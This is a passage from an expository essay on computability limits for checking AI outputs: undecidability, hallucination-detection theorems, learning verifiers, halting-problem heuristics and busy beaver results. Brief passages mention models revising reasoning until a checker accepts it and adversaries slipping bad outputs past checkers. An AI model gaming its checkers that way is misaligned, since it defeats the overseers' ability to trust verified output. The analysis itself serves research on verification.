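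Trying the amounts one after another would never finish, but Mojżesz Presburger published a method in 1929 that settles every claim of this kind. It removes the phrases "for every" and "there is" one at a time, replacing each with conditions on size and remainders. For example, "there is an a with a + a + a = m" becomes "m is divisible by 3". Eventually only statements about particular numbers are left, which a program can check by calculation. (The stamp claim is true because 8 is 3 + 5, 9 is 3 + 3 + 3, 10 is 5 + 5, and every larger amount is one of these plus some 3-cent stamps.) The method isn't always practical, because the time any such method needs grows doubly exponentially with the length of the claim in the worst case, as Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974.

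A checker can no longer always be right once claims about whole numbers may multiply one unknown by another. Checking that 317 × 24 = 7,608 is still trivial. But multiplication, combined with "for every" and "there is", makes it possible to define the prime numbers and so to state Goldbach's conjecture. A single number can also encode the complete record of a program's run, which turns "M halts on w" into a claim about whole numbers.

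Amer and colleagues derive from Gödel's first theorem that neither the true claims of this kind nor the false ones are even semi-decidable. A program that listed all the true claims would let us decide halting, by the same kind of search as in the earlier argument for Gödel's theorem. A program that listed all the false claims would also let us do this, because the negation of each is true.

A model that never writes anything false must leave out infinitely many true claims of arithmetic. A program can list everything the model ever outputs by trying all prompts and seeds, but no program can list all the true claims of arithmetic without also listing false ones. If the model left out only finitely many true claims, a program could add them to the list and complete it.

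The last kind of claim concerns what a program does when run. Rice's theorem is about the results a program returns, but a program can overwrite a file and never return anything. Amer and colleagues prove a version about actions, such as writing to a file or sending a command to a device. A property is undecidable if it depends only on which actions a program performs on each input, and some programs have it and others don't. Rice's proof still works, because the program `t` performs no action while it runs M on w.

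For a given input, "this script writes to a file at some point" is semi-decidable, like halting, because running the script will eventually confirm the claim if it is true. "It never writes to a file" is not semi-decidable. Truth in full arithmetic is harder still, since no checker can eventually confirm every true statement, or eventually refute every false one. The same limits apply to "this function returns a result on every input", which programmers often want to know.

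### Asking a narrower question

Restricting the question can make it decidable. The million-step tester is unsound for "does p halt on x?", but it is always right about "does p halt on x within a million steps?", because the correct answer for a program that needs a million and one steps is now no. The question "does p halt within a million steps on every input?" is also decidable, because p can read at most a million characters of its input in that time. A checker therefore has to try only finitely many beginnings of the input, though far too many to try in practice.

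The limit can differ from program to program. If a checker can compute from p's text the maximum number of steps p will take, it can run p to find out what it does. If the question covers every input, knowing that p always finishes isn't enough. For example, the running time of the earlier program `u` grows with n, so no single limit covers every n. A rule that only restricts the format of programs, such as requiring comments, doesn't help, because it doesn't restrict what they can compute.

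Claims in arithmetic can be bounded in the same way. A finite calculation can settle whether every even number from 4 to a billion is the sum of two primes. But in each case the checker answers a different question from the original one. Someone who wanted to know whether a loop ever ends may learn only that it runs for more than a million steps.

### Learning what is correct from examples

The checkers described so far need an exact definition of the bad outputs, which nobody can write for most of what people ask language models. For instance, no formal definition separates true statements about medieval trade from false ones, so a checker has to learn the difference from examples.

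Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask when a checker can detect hallucinations. A *hallucination* is a plausible but false output, which they formalize as any output outside the set K of correct statements. K is one of an infinite list of candidate sets $L_1, L_2, \dots$, each containing the statements that are true in one possible "world". The detector can look up whether a given statement belongs to a given candidate set, and whether the language model can output it. It receives correct statements one at a time, in any order, and every correct statement eventually appears.

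After each example, the detector gives a verdict on whether everything the model can output is correct, not just one answer. It succeeds if its verdicts are right from some point on, even if it never identifies that point.

In 1967 E. Mark Gold asked when a learner who sees such a stream of examples can eventually name the right set and stick to it. This is called identification in the limit. In their main theorem, Karbasi and colleagues prove that a list of candidates allows hallucination detection exactly when it allows identification in the limit.

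Building a detector from an identifier is simple. Once the identifier has settled on K, the detector searches more and more statements for one that the model can output but that isn't in K. An identifier can also be built from a detector. It runs the detector on each candidate as if the candidate were the output of a language model. It also rejects any candidate that lacks a correct statement once that statement appears among the examples. A candidate that contains all of K and more passes this second test, but its extra statements are false, so the detector eventually flags it. The identifier picks the first candidate on the list that has passed both tests so far, and in the end this is K.

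The oversized candidates cause the trouble. *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces* (Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju, 2026) gives a list of worlds on which every learner fails. The statements are strings of 0s and 1s. In world $L_n$, a string is correct unless it begins with n ones, and in world $L_\infty$ every string is correct. So 1101 is wrong in $L_1$ and $L_2$ and correct in all the others.

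Their argument also applies to detection. A model that can output every string hallucinates in each numbered world but not in $L_\infty$. Suppose the detector is shown strings that are correct in $L_1$. If this went on forever, "hallucinates" would be the right verdict, so a successful detector must return it at some point. When it does, the stream starts to include strings from $L_2$. The earlier strings are also correct in $L_2$, so the stream is still legitimate, and the detector must at some point return "hallucinates" again. The stream then moves to $L_3$, and so on. If each stage also shows the earliest string still missing, every string eventually appears. The whole stream is therefore a truthful presentation of $L_\infty$, where the model never hallucinates, yet the detector has returned "hallucinates" infinitely often.

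The halting problem plays no part in this, since a program can decide membership in any of these sets by counting the ones at the start of a string. The argument holds even if the detector isn't a program, so a detector with a perfect halting tester would fail too. The detector lacks information, because no number of correct examples shows that something else is incorrect. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) describes this obstacle as "one-sidedness".

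In 1980, Dana Angluin found the exact condition for identification. Each candidate must contain a finite "tell-tale" set of strings that no smaller candidate inside it fully contains. $L_\infty$ has no tell-tale, because any finite set of its strings fits inside $L_{m+1}$, where m is the length of the longest opening run of ones in the set. Every finite list of candidates meets the condition, but most infinite lists that researchers have studied don't.

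The sets of facts people care about may not be nested like this. Suppose every statement has a negation and each world contains exactly one of the two. Then no world can be part of a larger one, because any extra statement would contradict a negation already in the smaller world. Angluin's condition therefore holds automatically, so correct examples are enough. For instance, "Sydney is not the capital of Australia" is a correct example that also identifies an error. But this requires every true negation to appear among the examples eventually, and people seldom write down denials of things that nobody has claimed.

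Producing correct statements takes less information than detecting incorrect ones. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that for any list of infinite candidate sets, a generator can eventually output only new, correct strings. In the example, it can output only strings that begin with 0, which are correct in every world. But *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves that for most lists, a model that also covers all the remaining correct strings must hallucinate.

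### What labelled errors add

Karbasi and colleagues prove that detecting hallucinations is always possible if every statement, correct or incorrect, eventually appears among the examples with a label saying which it is. The detector keeps a list of the statements labelled incorrect and checks whether the model can output any of them. If the model hallucinates, at least one of its possible outputs is incorrect, and that statement will eventually appear on the list.

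This detector doesn't use the candidate worlds, because the labeller decides which claims are true. If K is the set of true claims of full arithmetic, it is undecidable, so no program could supply the labels.

A checker does need the list of candidates to judge a statement that nobody has labelled yet. Gold's method, which Kalavasis and colleagues restate, always uses the first candidate on the list that agrees with all the labels so far. Each wrong candidate before K disagrees with K about some statement, and is ruled out once that statement is labelled. Only finitely many candidates come before K, so the method eventually settles on K. In the example with 0s and 1s, the single label "111 is incorrect" rules out every candidate except $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_3$. If 110 is correct, only $L_3$ is left.

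Several kinds of information make detection possible, so Karbasi and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that expert feedback, and negative examples in particular, is "fundamentally necessary". *Language Generation in the Limit* (2025) proves that a learner can identify K from any countable list if it may keep asking whether particular strings are correct. Charikar and colleagues use only correct strings, but annotate each one. At every point in the string, the annotation counts the next characters that could still lead to a correct string, and adds one if the string so far is already correct. In $L_3$ the annotation after 11 is 2, because only a 0 may follow. In $L_\infty$ it is 3. A learner can therefore tell from the single annotated string 110 in $L_3$ that no correct string begins with 111. Charikar and colleagues compare these annotations to comments in source code.

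Some information about errors is not enough to learn which statements are correct. In *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the learner sees pairs of statements and knows that exactly one in each pair is correct, but not which one. If two candidate worlds have no correct statement in common, a single statement known to be correct would distinguish them. But a stream of pairs with one statement from each world can fit both, so the learner can never tell them apart.

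### How many examples a checker needs

Success "in the limit" comes with no deadline. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, work out how many examples are enough when the right checker is one of finitely many candidates. Each example is a problem with a step-by-step solution, labelled as correct or marked at its first faulty step. The learner picks any candidate that agrees with all the labels. A candidate that errs on at least a fraction ε of solutions agrees with m random examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. So with N candidates,

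$$m = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln N + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

examples are enough to get an error rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million candidates, a 1% error rate and 99% confidence, that is about 1,840 examples.

This guarantee covers solutions drawn from the same source as the examples. Balcan and colleagues point out that it no longer holds if a model revises its reasoning after each rejection until the checker accepts it, which is how developers often use checkers.

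A stricter goal is to learn, from correct solutions alone, a checker that never accepts a faulty one. Suppose there are N possible solutions and N candidate checkers, each of which rejects a different solution and accepts the rest. A correct example eliminates only the candidate that rejects it, so the learner has to see most of the solutions before it can safely accept most of them. The number of examples needed can therefore grow in proportion to N rather than log N.

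*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) shows that allowing a checker one wrong acceptance can greatly reduce the number of correct solutions it rejects. The checker judges solutions one at a time and gets feedback on whether each judgment was right. In an example with N solutions, one of them faulty, a checker that must never accept the faulty one may have to reject each of the N − 1 correct solutions the first time it appears. A checker allowed one wrong acceptance can accept every solution until it accepts the faulty one, and can then reject that one whenever it reappears.

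## Do the theorems say how often a model must be wrong?

The theorems give no minimum error rate for a language model in ordinary use. They prove that a model that always answers certain classes of question must make infinitely many errors, but those errors can be a tiny share of the answers people see. Several papers still present the result as a proof that hallucination is inevitable. The proof in the paper that began this debate doesn't depend on the halting problem.

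### A truth function that contradicts every model

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) treat a language model as a program that always finishes and returns one text for each input. A truth function f gives the single correct output f(s) for every input s. A model hallucinates if, however many correct examples it has trained on, its output differs from f(s) for at least one input s.

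Their proof is a diagonal argument. Take any collection of models that a program can list one after another, as $h_0, h_1, h_2, \dots$, and give a model a separate entry for each number of training examples it has seen. List all possible inputs as $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$. Now choose each value of f so that

$$f(s_i) \neq h_i(s_i).$$

Every model on the list is then wrong at least once. To make each model wrong infinitely often, Xu and colleagues make $f(s_i)$ differ from the outputs of all the models $h_0, \dots, h_i$, so model $h_k$ is wrong on $s_k$ and on every later input.

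Training on correct answers doesn't help, because f can be defined one input at a time. After the answers to the first j inputs are fixed, the answer to a later input can be chosen to differ from the one given by a model trained on those j inputs.

No program can list exactly the programs that always finish, but a program can list all those with a polynomial time limit. According to Xu and colleagues, these include every existing language model. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) goes further and describes a single truth function on which every computable model errs infinitely often. That function can't be computable, since a program for it would be a model that never errs.

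Xu and colleagues infer that no model can prevent itself from hallucinating, so self-verification can't remove every error. They also conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world, because their formal world is part of the real one, but this doesn't follow. The theorem is that there is *some* truth function f on which all the models err, and the proof chooses f to make them err. If "What is 2 + 2?" is the thousandth input and any of the first thousand models answers "4", then f gives some other answer. A model can therefore be wrong according to f and still get all real arithmetic right.

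They exempt models that use search engines or calculators, arguing that these tools provide information about f from outside the training examples. That is right only if the tool's contents depend on f. A calculator is a fixed program, so a model with a calculator is another entry on the list.

The argument also assumes that the model answers. Xu and colleagues accept that a model which never answers never hallucinates, and that a model may write "I don't know" any number of times. But once it answers a question it hasn't seen, some truth function makes that answer wrong. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) objects that a model can avoid many of these supposedly inevitable errors by writing "I don't know", and that not every error should be called a hallucination. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, counts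 only incorrect definite answers as hallucinations. A system can avoid them all by always abstaining, so the theorems limit how many questions it can safely answer. Imamura adds that such worst-case results don't estimate how often real models hallucinate.

### The halting problem as the truth function

Fixing the task in advance is one way to answer the complaint that the truth function is artificial. Xu and colleagues mention the task of listing all strings of length n over a two-letter alphabet. There are $2^n$ of them, about a trillion for n = 40, so a model with a polynomial time limit must fail once n is large enough.

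In *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, Shi, Xi and colleagues (2025) apply the halting problem to a model that reads a program and assigns probabilities to "halts" and "doesn't halt". They prove that for infinitely many programs, the model gives the correct verdict at most half the probability. If there were only finitely many such programs, adding a table of their correct verdicts would turn the model into a halting tester, which can't exist. The earlier proof that checkers for undecidable classes err infinitely often uses the same argument.

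Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, give the same table argument for models that answer yes or no. They consider the result relevant in practice because users ask questions such as "Will this loop terminate?", but the proof doesn't show that any of the infinitely many errors falls on a question somebody will ask. The theorem also applies only to models that always give a verdict, so it doesn't cover the million-step tester, which abstains when time runs out and is never wrong about halting.

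Shi and colleagues also claim an "absolute escape" through retrieval, in which software looks up documents for the model. They represent retrieval as an oracle, an imaginary device that answers every question correctly. Real retrieval software is a program that searches a finite store of documents, so a model combined with it is still a program, and the halting theorem applies to it too.

### Infinitely many errors with almost no probability

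Suppose the possible questions are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and users ask question i with probability $2^{-i}$. A model that is wrong on every question after the twentieth makes infinitely many errors, but the probability that a user's question is one it gets wrong is $2^{-20}$, about one in a million.

Something similar can happen when a model generates statements instead of answering questions. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) gives a list of candidate worlds for which no generator is guaranteed to make only finitely many errors, but a generator can make errors so rarely that their share of its output tends to zero.

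Suzuki and colleagues prove that, for any truth function and any fixed source of questions, enough training data makes the probability of a wrong answer arbitrarily small. They assume that the training questions are drawn independently from the same source as the users' questions and that every training answer is correct. The truth function needn't be computable, and a question may have several acceptable answers.

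The proof uses a program that memorises its training examples. It repeats the stored answer when it recognises a question, and otherwise returns an empty text. To get the error rate below ε:

1. Choose a length n such that longer questions have a total probability of at most ε/2. Let k be the number of possible questions up to that length.
2. Set aside the rarest of these k questions, as long as their total probability stays below ε/2. Each question that remains has a probability of at least ε/(2k).
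3. The chance that m random examples all miss a particular remaining question is at most $(1-\varepsilon/2k)^m \le e^{-m\varepsilon/2k}$. There are at most k such questions, so the chance of missing any of them is at most $k\,e^{-m\varepsilon/2k}$.

That chance falls below δ when

$$m > \frac{2k}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{k}{\delta}.$$

The memoriser then errs only on questions that are too long or too rare, which together have a probability below ε. (If it wrote "I don't know" instead of an empty text, it would never be wrong at all.)

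The amount of data required is impractical. With an alphabet of 27 characters and questions of up to 20 characters, k is about $4.4 \times 10^{28}$, and reaching an error rate of 1% with 99% confidence takes about $6 \times 10^{32}$ examples. Suzuki and colleagues don't suggest building models this way. They also prove that, without assumptions about the truth function, every training method needs a huge amount of data. If a method sees at most half as many examples as there are possible questions, then some truth function and some source of questions give it an expected error rate of at least one half.

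This is a lower bound on an error rate, but it comes from missing data and would hold even for a learner that no computer could run. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that when hallucination is a problem in practice, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not the diagonal argument. That seems right for Xu and colleagues' argument. For halting questions, though, requiring correct training answers assumes away much of the difficulty, since no program can supply the right answer for every example that might come up.

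### A finite table is almost always right

Amer and colleagues' exact-checker theorem requires the bad outputs to form a decidable set, but they point out that a checker can be almost always right without that condition. For any probability distribution over outputs and any small δ > 0, some finite set U of outputs has total probability greater than 1 − δ, because the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1. A checker can store a table of the good outputs in U, accept those, and reject everything else. It never accepts a bad output, and it rejects a good one with probability less than δ.

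Such a checker exists whether or not the set of bad outputs is decidable, but someone has to fill in its table. If the set of bad outputs is undecidable, no single algorithm can do this for every finite set U. Given a set containing only the text w, such an algorithm would produce a checker that accepts w exactly if w is good, so it could be used to decide whether any text is bad. People may still manage to determine which texts in a particular U are bad, using whatever methods they can find.

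### Most programs can be easy

The halting problem covers every program, including many that nobody would write. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2013) proves that for one common kind of Turing machine, a quick test answers almost all halting questions.

Their machine has n states and a tape that has a left end but is infinite to the right. Each cell holds a 0 or a 1, and the tape starts with only 0s. For each combination of state and symbol, the program specifies what to write, which way to move, and which state comes next, possibly the halt state. That makes 4(n + 1) possible instructions for each of 2n combinations, or $(4(n+1))^{2n}$ programs in all. If the machine moves left from the first cell, it falls off the tape, and the run ends without counting as a halt.

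The test runs a program until it halts, falls off the tape, or returns to a state it has already been in, which takes at most n steps. The test gives an answer in the first two cases but not in the third. As n grows, the share of programs for which it gives no answer tends to zero.

The test succeeds because most random programs crash within a few steps by moving off the left end of the tape. A random program with many states nearly always spends its first steps in states it hasn't visited before. Its instruction for a new state is as likely to move left as right, so its position on the tape follows a random walk. George Pólya proved in 1921 that such a walk eventually reaches the left end with probability 1. Exactly half of all programs fall off on the first step, and about five eighths of programs with many states fall off within three.

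The proof fails on a tape that is infinite in both directions, because there is no end for the head to fall off. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, described the question for machines with such tapes as still open. For large n, about 13.5% of these machines' programs ($1/e^2$) are still easy to decide, because they contain no instruction that leads to the halt state and so can never halt.

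Results of this kind depend heavily on what counts as a program. Hamkins and Miasnikov note that if we treat texts with syntax errors as programs that do nothing, almost every program becomes trivial. Valmari (2013), in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, calls this kind of effect "an anomaly stealing the result" and illustrates it with an invented language, SpaciousC++. A SpaciousC++ program runs as ordinary C++ if the first half of its text consists of spaces, and otherwise halts at once. Any C++ program can be rewritten in SpaciousC++, yet a tester that only checks for the spaces can tell whether nearly every program halts.

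### Encodings that keep a share of hard cases

Other encodings have the opposite effect. Calude and Desfontaines (2015), in *Universality and Almost Decidability*, let every positive whole number stand for a program. Odd numbers stand for program 1, numbers divisible by 2 but not by 4 for program 2, numbers divisible by 4 but not by 8 for program 3, and so on. A fraction $2^{-m}$ of all numbers therefore stands for program m.

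If a sound tester always finishes but is allowed to abstain, there is some program m for which it abstains on every number, so at least $2^{-m}$ of all numbers stay unsettled. Otherwise, we could decide halting by running the tester on a program's numbers until it returned a verdict. The unsettled share is never zero, but it can be very small. A table with the answers for the first 20 programs settles all but about one number in a million.

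Bienvenu and colleagues prove a stronger result for *optimal* languages, in which the shortest program for any output is at most a fixed amount longer than in any other language. For every tester, including one that tosses coins, the share of programs up to length n on which it errs or fails to answer stays above some positive number once n is large.

The proof uses the number of programs of at most n bits that halt. Anyone who knows this number can find out which of them halt, run those, and name a text that none of them outputs. If the number had a description much shorter than n bits, a program of fewer than n bits could output that text, which is a contradiction. A tester that failed on at most $2^{n-d}$ programs would provide such a description if d were large enough. Counting the programs it labels as halting gives the number to within about $2^{n-d}$, and roughly n − d more bits correct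 the error. So d can't grow without limit, and the failure share, about $2^{-d}$, can't shrink to zero.

Every tester's share of failures exceeds the same positive number for infinitely many lengths n. The theorem doesn't give this number, which depends on the language. It's unclear how much the theorem applies to languages people use. Valmari proved a similar result for languages in which every program has equivalents that make up a fixed share of all longer programs, but could not determine whether C++ is such a language.

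### Programs that are still running

A tester that has run a program for a long time might reasonably suspect that it will never stop. Calude and Stay, in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, consider a toy machine with eight programs. Two stop at the first step, four stop between the eighth and sixteenth steps, and two never stop. After five steps, four of the six programs still running will eventually stop, so a program still running at that point has a two-thirds probability of halting.

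No algorithm can compute these tables for programs of every length. Calude and Stay instead assume a computable probability distribution over running times, and prove that one can then compute, for any k, a time T after which the probability that a program still halts is below $2^{-k}$. In their main example T is k plus a constant, so each extra step of waiting halves the bound.

That result looks far too good because it assumes a probability distribution over running times. Any such distribution makes sufficiently long running times rare, whatever the program. The theorem gives a real error rate only if the programs' running times actually follow the assumed distribution.

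They defend the assumption with an argument about which stopping times are possible. If a program of N bits halts after t steps, "run this program and count the steps" describes t in slightly more than N bits. Most numbers far above $2^N$ have no description that short, so few of them can be stopping times for N-bit programs. But the program being checked may still halt at one of those few times. For example, $10^{100}$ has a very short description, and a short program that counts to it will halt.

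### Questions chosen because they are hard

An error rate averaged over random programs is weak evidence of how often a language model errs on the questions people ask it. Most random programs are junk, but people usually ask about loops they wrote for a purpose. Many of these are easy, such as a loop that counts to ten. But people also ask because they couldn't work out the answer themselves. A mathematician might naturally ask about the four-line Goldbach program, which hardly affects any average over random programs. The error rate on real questions could be higher or lower than on random ones, and only measurement can determine it.

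Even a measured average doesn't carry over to someone who looks for failures. Amer and colleagues suppose that a fraction α of uses comes from an adversary, who gets a bad output past the checker with probability σ, at a cost of at least λ each time. The expected loss per use is then at least

$$\alpha\,\sigma\,\lambda,$$

whatever the checker's average error on ordinary outputs. If one use in a thousand is an attack and half of the attacks succeed, one use in 2,000 does harm, even if the checker errs on only one ordinary output in a million. The theorems supply none of these three numbers.

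Scripts that do the opposite of what the model predicts may be a vanishingly small share of all programs, but anyone looking for a failure can write one.

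## Can a system recognise the questions it cannot settle?

A system can find out which questions it fails to settle within a fixed time limit by trying them. It can't in general find out which of those it would settle with more time. Some sound method can settle any given halting question, so a label like "nobody can ever settle this" would always be wrong.

### A checker with a third answer

Let C be a checker for programs that take no input. It always stops, it never errs, and it returns "halts", "never halts" or "not settled". Such checkers are easy to write. For example, C could run a program for a million steps and watch for a repeated configuration along the way. Now build this program around C:

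```
def D():
    if C(text of D) == "never halts":
        stop
    else:
        loop forever
```

If C returned "never halts", D would halt and C would be wrong. If C returned "halts", D would loop forever and C would also be wrong. Since C is never wrong, it must return "not settled". D then takes the second branch and never halts.

So the question about D has a definite answer, and anyone who knows that C is sound can work it out without running anything. Someone who doesn't trust C can run it on D, wait for the verdict and see which branch D takes. C can't do the same, because it would have to finish simulating its own run before that run ended.

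A programmer can now patch the checker. Let C₁ return "never halts" when its input is the text of D, and otherwise whatever C returns. C₁ is also sound, because D still calls the old C and so behaves as before. C₁ settles D as well as everything that C settles. But the same construction gives a program D₁ on which C₁ must return "not settled". Patching C₁ to handle D₁ gives C₂, and so on. Every sound checker of this kind can therefore be improved.

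A single program could recognise D, D₁, D₂ and all their successors by their common pattern and return "never halts" for each. This checker would be better than any in the sequence, but it is still one program, so the same construction gives a program it can't settle.

Two sound checkers never contradict each other, so a third checker can run both and return any definite verdict either one gives. For any single program, there is also a sound checker that settles it by returning the right verdict on that program and "not settled" on everything else. Whether a checker returns "not settled" therefore depends on its method and budget as well as on the question.

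### Proving that a question is out of reach

Suppose a system looks for proofs in a consistent formal system F with enough arithmetic for Gödel's theorems to apply. Then F can't prove, for any question, that the system will never settle it, however long it searches.

An inconsistent system proves every sentence, since anything follows from a contradiction. A proof that some sentence is unprovable in F is therefore also a proof that F is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, F cannot supply such a proof if it is consistent. This is why independence results come with a condition. For example, Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that if ZFC is consistent, it doesn't settle the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets.

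F can still prove statements with a budget in them, such as "no proof of up to a million symbols settles this question".

A stronger system may be able to prove that F never settles some question. If the question is whether a program p halts, that proof also answers it. F can settle the question for every program that halts, so p must run forever. Similarly, knowing that the checker must fail on D reveals the answer for D.

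### No computable budget is large enough

Any budget that a program can compute from the text of p is too small for some programs that halt, so some programs still running when time is up would eventually have stopped, and the flag cannot be exact. If the budget were always large enough, we could decide halting by running p for that many steps, which is impossible. The budget is in fact too small for infinitely many halting programs, because if it failed for only finitely many, we could correct those mistakes with a table and again decide halting.

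The busy beaver value BB(n) is the smallest number of steps that is enough to tell whether any two-symbol Turing machine with n states, started on a blank tape, will halt. The values for one to five states are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. No program can compute BB(n), or even an upper bound on it, for every n.

If we ran all the n-state machines in parallel, we would have the right Busy Beaver value for n once the last machine that ever halts had done so. Aaronson explains in *Busy Beaver Updates* that we wouldn't know we had it, because some machines would still be running. Each of those needs its own proof that it never halts.

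The five-state case followed this pattern. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the machine that runs for 47,176,870 steps before halting, as a table of records in BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* shows. That number was the right budget, but for 35 years nobody could prove it. The proof came in 2024, and its developers posted a paper on it in September 2025, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2025), a monthly digest of busy beaver research. A checker for five-state machines no longer needs a third answer. It can run a machine for 47,176,870 steps, which takes a modern computer about a second, and return "never halts" if the machine is still running.

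The third answer is still necessary for six-state machines. As of October 30, 2026, BusyBeaverWiki listed 608 undecided six-state machines, counting two machines as one if the answer for one implies the answer for the other. A year earlier it listed 1,618. Progress sped up in September, and BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) gives much of the credit to AI solvers. More than 12 million seven-state machines remain undecided.

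Contributors have run all the remaining six-state machines for at least $10^{13}$ steps. That sounds like a lot until one looks at the current record, a six-state machine that halts after more than

$$10\uparrow\uparrow(10\uparrow\uparrow(10\uparrow\uparrow 8))$$

steps. Here 10↑↑8 is a tower of powers, 10 to the 10 to the 10 and so on, with eight tens in it. The next number is a tower with *that* many tens, and the bound is a tower with as many tens as the next number. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) points out that nobody could physically write such numbers in standard notation. No computer could run this machine to the end one step at a time either. In principle the number of steps is a certificate of halting, but here people need a proof that skips over most of the run.

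### Machines that probably never halt

Some of the undecided machines come down to recognisable problems in number theory. The best known, Antihydra, halts exactly if this short program does:

```
a = 8
b = 0
while b is not -1:
    if a is even: b = b + 2
    else:         b = b - 1
    a = a + (half of a, rounded down)
stop
```

The number a grows by about half each time, and the program stops if odd values ever outnumber even ones by more than two to one. This resembles the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about what happens when we repeatedly halve a number if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd.

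If the values of a were even or odd like tosses of a fair coin, b would rise by one half per round on average. The chance of it ever falling from b to −1 would be about $0.618^{\,b+1}$, which is less than $10^{-200}$ at b = 1,000. Contributors call machines like Antihydra "probviously" non-halting, a blend of "probably" and "obviously". But the values of a aren't random, and nobody has proved that they behave enough like coin tosses to keep b from reaching −1, so a sound checker must still return "not settled".

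The same kind of reasoning is much less decisive for another six-state machine, which BusyBeaverWiki gives a 3/5 chance of settling into a repeating pattern and a 2/5 chance of halting.

### A machine that set theory cannot settle

Antihydra may only need a cleverer proof, but for some larger machines, the standard axioms of set theory contain no proof. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* describes machines that search for a contradiction in ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice) and halt if they find one. If ZF is consistent, such a machine never halts, but ZF can't prove it, as in Shiraishi's quantum example. Adding the axiom of choice doesn't change which machines can be proved non-halting.

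The first record for the smallest machine whose halting can't be settled in ZF was set in May 2016. That machine had 7,910 states, and it tests a statement by the logician Harvey Friedman instead of searching for a contradiction. By August 2025 the record was down to 432 states. Four new records followed within eleven days in October 2026, mostly with help from AI models, and the record is now 215 states.

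ZF can't prove the value of BB(215) either. If it could, it could also prove that this machine is still running after BB(215) steps and therefore never halts. A correct step limit exists, but ZF can't prove that any particular number is large enough. Stronger axioms may settle BB(215), but for any sound system whose theorems a program can list, there is a number of states at and above which the system can't prove any busy beaver value.

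The five-state proof needs only ZF, so ZF first fails somewhere between 6 and 215 states, inclusive. Aaronson once conjectured that this happens by 20 states. In a comment under *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, he suggested that the enormous six-state numbers were a reason to lower any such guess.

Most people who accept ZF are confident that the 215-state machine never halts, because they trust ZF to be consistent. They are in the same position as someone who trusts C and thinks about D. Adding "ZF is consistent" as an axiom, much like patching C to get C₁, produces a system that can prove the machine never halts, but there is another machine that the new system cannot settle.

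### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about the zeta function, which is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. According to the hypothesis, all the points where the function equals zero lie on one line in the complex plane, apart from some well-understood exceptions. Although the hypothesis is not about programs, it is true if and only if a certain program never halts.

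Jeffrey Lagarias published a convenient way to see this in 2002. Let $H_n = 1 + \tfrac12 + \cdots + \tfrac1n$, and let

$$R(n) = H_n + e^{H_n}\ln H_n.$$

Lagarias proved that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly if, for every positive whole number n, the divisors of n add up to at most R(n). For n = 12 the divisors are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12. They add up to 28, and R(12) is about 28.32, so the test is close but 12 passes. The following program looks for a number that fails:

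```
for N = 1, 2, 3, ...:
    for each n from 1 to N:
        work out R(n) to N decimal places
        if the divisors of n certainly add up to more than R(n):
            stop
```

If the hypothesis were false, some n would fail the test, and the program would eventually compute R(n) precisely enough to detect the failure. Since the hypothesis is true, the program runs forever. No step-limited run could have confirmed this, because the next number might fail, however many have passed. A checker that only runs programs would have to return "not settled" however many steps it was allowed.

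In August 2026, no one else could give a better verdict. Anthropic reported that its language model Claude hadn't resolved the hypothesis when asked to, though the attempt led to a new result on a related problem. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the hypothesis itself as no closer to a solution.

Three months later, on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found while working with Claude (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities that maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. They confirmed that Mathlib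 states the hypothesis correctly, that Alpöge's code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several separately written checkers accept the proof.

One of those checkers took about 28 minutes, according to the log in Sutherland (2026), *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. So a computer can now check, in about half an hour, a certificate that a particular program runs forever.

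The August verdict of "not settled" was correct at the time. By November only the method had changed. The question was the same, and the proof needed no new axioms, since Sutherland found that it depends only on Lean's three standard ones. In August nobody could have known whether the search hadn't gone far enough or the axioms were too weak, and "not settled" covers both cases. A system that stores such a verdict should also store the date, the method and the budget, because someone may need to try again.

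### The consistent reasoning paradox

So far the hard questions have been about programs or deep mathematics. Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* that the same problem arises with elementary arithmetic once a system must handle every wording of a question.

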